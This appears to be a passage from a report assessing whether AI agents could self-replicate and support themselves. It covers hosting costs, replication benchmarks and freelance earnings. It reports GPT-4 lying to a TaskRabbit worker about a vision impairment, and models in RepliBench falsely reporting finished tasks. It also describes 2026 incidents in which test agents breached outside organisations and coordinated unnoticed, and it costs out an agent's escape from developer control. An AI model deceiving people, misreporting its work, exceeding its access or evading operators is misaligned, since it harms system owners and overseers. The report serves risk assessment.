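An agent can avoid this dependence by running a model with open weights, which anyone can download. No company can withdraw a copy that the agent already has, but the agent now needs hardware that can run it. The memory needed for the weights alone is

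memory = number of weights × bytes per weight.

A model with 400 billion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 400 gigabytes of memory, which would fill five graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. Renting all five for 30 days, at an assumed $2 an hour each, costs $7,200, whether or not the agent does any work.

| | Company's model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Tokens used | Hardware, even when idle |
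| Hardware the agent must find | A small server | Several large graphics processors |
| Who can stop it | The model company or the server's host | The hardware's owner or host |

Renting the processors also requires an account, which the hosting company can close. An agent with a spare copy of its weights and notes could move to another host, but only if it could open an account there and pay.

Open models are also somewhat weaker. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put them four to eight months behind closed models in 2025. The eight-month estimate came from METR's time horizons, which are probably the better guide here because a self-sustaining agent has to complete long tasks.

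### GPT-4 and the hired worker

In one of the earliest tests of these abilities, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. The tasks included setting up an open-source language model on a new server, phishing a particular person, making high-level plans and hiring people for simple jobs. OpenAI reported that GPT-4, with no special training for these tasks, was "ineffective" at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

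A much smaller episode became famous. Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around CAPTCHA* (2023) describes how GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA. The worker asked, apparently half joking, whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an excuse. It then claimed to have a vision impairment.

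People did much of the rest. GPT-4 had no working browser tool, so a researcher carried out its commands on the web pages. The critical essay *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* points out that ARC also provided the money for the worker. The test therefore shows that GPT-4 could write a convincing lie when a question threatened its task, but not that it could have opened the account, earned the fee or operated the website.

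However, an agent can defeat the purpose of a CAPTCHA by paying a person to solve it, so money can sometimes make up for a missing ability.

### RepliBench, one part at a time

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, divides replication into four abilities and tests them separately. It has 20 evaluations, each with several tasks, and uses simulated versions of services such as cloud providers where possible. The institute tested seven leading models.

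| Ability | Example of a task | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Struggled against more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud account, or pass an identity check | Handled cloud websites and cryptocurrency well; failed the identity check completely |
| Replicating onto computers | Install a working copy, which must then do the same | Struggled |
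| Persistence | Keep control of a network of machines | Struggled to build a lasting set-up from scratch |

The models did best where a website or program gave them a well-defined set of choices. They also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. The identity check required a photograph of a made-up person and a matching identity card, and many of the cards were crude drawings. The UK AI Security Institute expected newer image generators to improve these results substantially.

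The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on the hardest versions of nine. This headline score is more lenient than it looks, because a model needs only a 6.7% chance of success on each attempt to meet the standard if the attempts are independent. An agent can run a faulty installation script ten times without much harm, but a bank is unlikely to let the same applicant submit ten different identity cards.

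Other features of the test may have lowered the scores. Some models identified the test as a simulation and refused to continue, and others skipped subtasks that seemed ethically dubious. Some reported that they had finished when they had done nothing, which would be just as much of a problem outside the test.

The scores have risen quickly. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute nevertheless judged models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

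An agent that succeeds 60% of the time at each of four stages has only a 13% chance of completing all four (0.6⁴), if the stages are independent and it gets one attempt at each. The actual scores varied by stage and were higher for obtaining computing power and money than for installing copies and keeping them running. Because the tasks were simplified versions of the real ones, failure is stronger evidence that an agent can't replicate than success is that it can. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model would try to replicate on its own.

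The institute's latest published scores appear to come from the third quarter of 2025, before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that wrote the compiler. Current models would probably do better, but it is unclear how much of the improvement would be in the later stages, where progress matters most.

### The Remote Labor Index

An agent that rents a server has to keep paying for it. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, offer the best published evidence on whether agents can do work that people pay for. They bought samples of past work from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork and added some projects from elsewhere, for a total of 240 in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work.

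The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the most expensive cost over $10,000. Three people compared the agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. They agreed with each other 94% of the time.

At the launch in October 2025, Manus, a commercial product, did best, succeeding on 2.5% of the projects and earning $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Five other agents succeeded on between 0.8% and 2.1%. Judges found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables and missing parts in 36%. Some agents delivered an eight-second video instead of the eight minutes requested. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and simple data graphics.

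By mid-2026, the best score had risen to 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Some of the gain probably came from the new scaffold, which gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a separate critic agent that inspected the work and sent it back for changes.

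Unlike in METR's software tests, agents were no less successful on projects that took people longer. A model that finishes in minutes programming that would take a person hours can fail to transcribe a short piece of music. The length of a job is therefore a poor guide to which freelance work an agent should accept.

### A break-even example

Let *q* be the share of projects that clients accept, *v* the average price of an accepted project and *c* the average cost of an attempt. If clients pay only for work they accept, the expected profit per attempt is

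qv − c.

The agent breaks even when *c* equals *qv*. The 240 projects were worth about $600 each on average, but Manus's six successes averaged only $287. The published scores for the newer models don't include their earnings, so the table uses both prices for them. It also shows the most each agent could spend per project. These limits come from the Center for AI Safety for the newer models and from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* for Manus.

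| Agent | Projects accepted (%) | Income per attempt at $287 ($) | Income per attempt at $600 ($) | Spending limit per attempt ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, 2025 | 2.5 | 7 | – | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 | 18 | 38 | 50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3 | 24 | 50 | 50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8 | 45 | 95 | 150 |

Fable 5 would have to spend less than $45 per attempt to make money at the lower price, or less than $95 at the higher one. Its average cost was below $150, because the testers chose the limits so that most projects would finish without reaching them, but it could have been above or below the break-even point.

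The agent also has fixed monthly costs *F*, such as servers and subscriptions. To cover these, it needs

n = F / (qv − c)

attempts a month. If Fable 5 spends $60 per attempt, earns $600 for each success and has $500 of fixed costs, it needs 15 attempts a month. At $287 per success it loses money on every attempt, so more work only makes the loss bigger.

An agent that makes a profit on average could still run out of money, because its income would be irregular. With 15 attempts a month and a 15.8% success rate, it has a 7.6% chance of earning nothing in a given month, and a 61% chance of at least one such month in a year. It would need savings or credit to cover its costs in those months. It would also disappoint about 13 clients a month, which would soon ruin its rating on a freelance site.

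With open weights, almost all of the cost is fixed. The agent would need about 25 successes a month, at $287 each, to cover the $7,200 for the five processors in the earlier example. That would take about 160 attempts at Fable 5's success rate, and an open model would probably succeed less often.

An agent could do much better by accepting only the jobs it is good at, such as audio editing or logos, but it would have to predict which work a client will accept, and agents tend to overrate their own work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, but the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was malformed. An agent that relied on a similar judge would submit a lot of work that clients reject.

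The prices may not last either. Once an agent can make an acceptable logo for $20 of computing, a client can run the same model instead of paying the agent $200. The agent would then have to compete on something other than the model, such as its reputation or regular customers.

The benchmark also leaves out much of a freelancer's job. Each agent received a complete brief and didn't have to find the client, ask questions or collect payment. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that even high scores on such self-contained tasks wouldn't show that an agent could do a whole job.

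Results from their own organisation, Epoch AI, support this. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of the staff's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the scoring criteria on average, and a client may well pay nothing for work that incomplete. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two newer ones in its title, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

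### Access that nobody granted

These calculations assume that an agent pays for its resources and uses only the access people give it. In the summer of 2026, agents under test reached outside systems without authorisation. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks.

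On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. In September the UK AI Security Institute published results from a full simulation, according to The Next Web. In 29.2% of runs, a pre-release GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards off completed an attack that nobody had requested, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

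A list of the accounts and permissions people have given an agent is therefore no longer a reliable guide to what it can access. Unauthorised access could also change the break-even calculation, because an agent that uses someone else's computers doesn't pay for them, but it would still have to keep that access after the owner noticed.

The agents in these incidents didn't have to survive on their own. They ran on their developers' models and computers, and METR judged that the main motive for the Hugging Face attack was to understand how the test was scored. The attack lasted three days, whereas an agent sustaining itself would have to pay bills and recover from failures for months. But OpenAI didn't identify its own agents as the likely attackers until a week after the attack ended, and an operator can't deliberately shut down activity it hasn't noticed.
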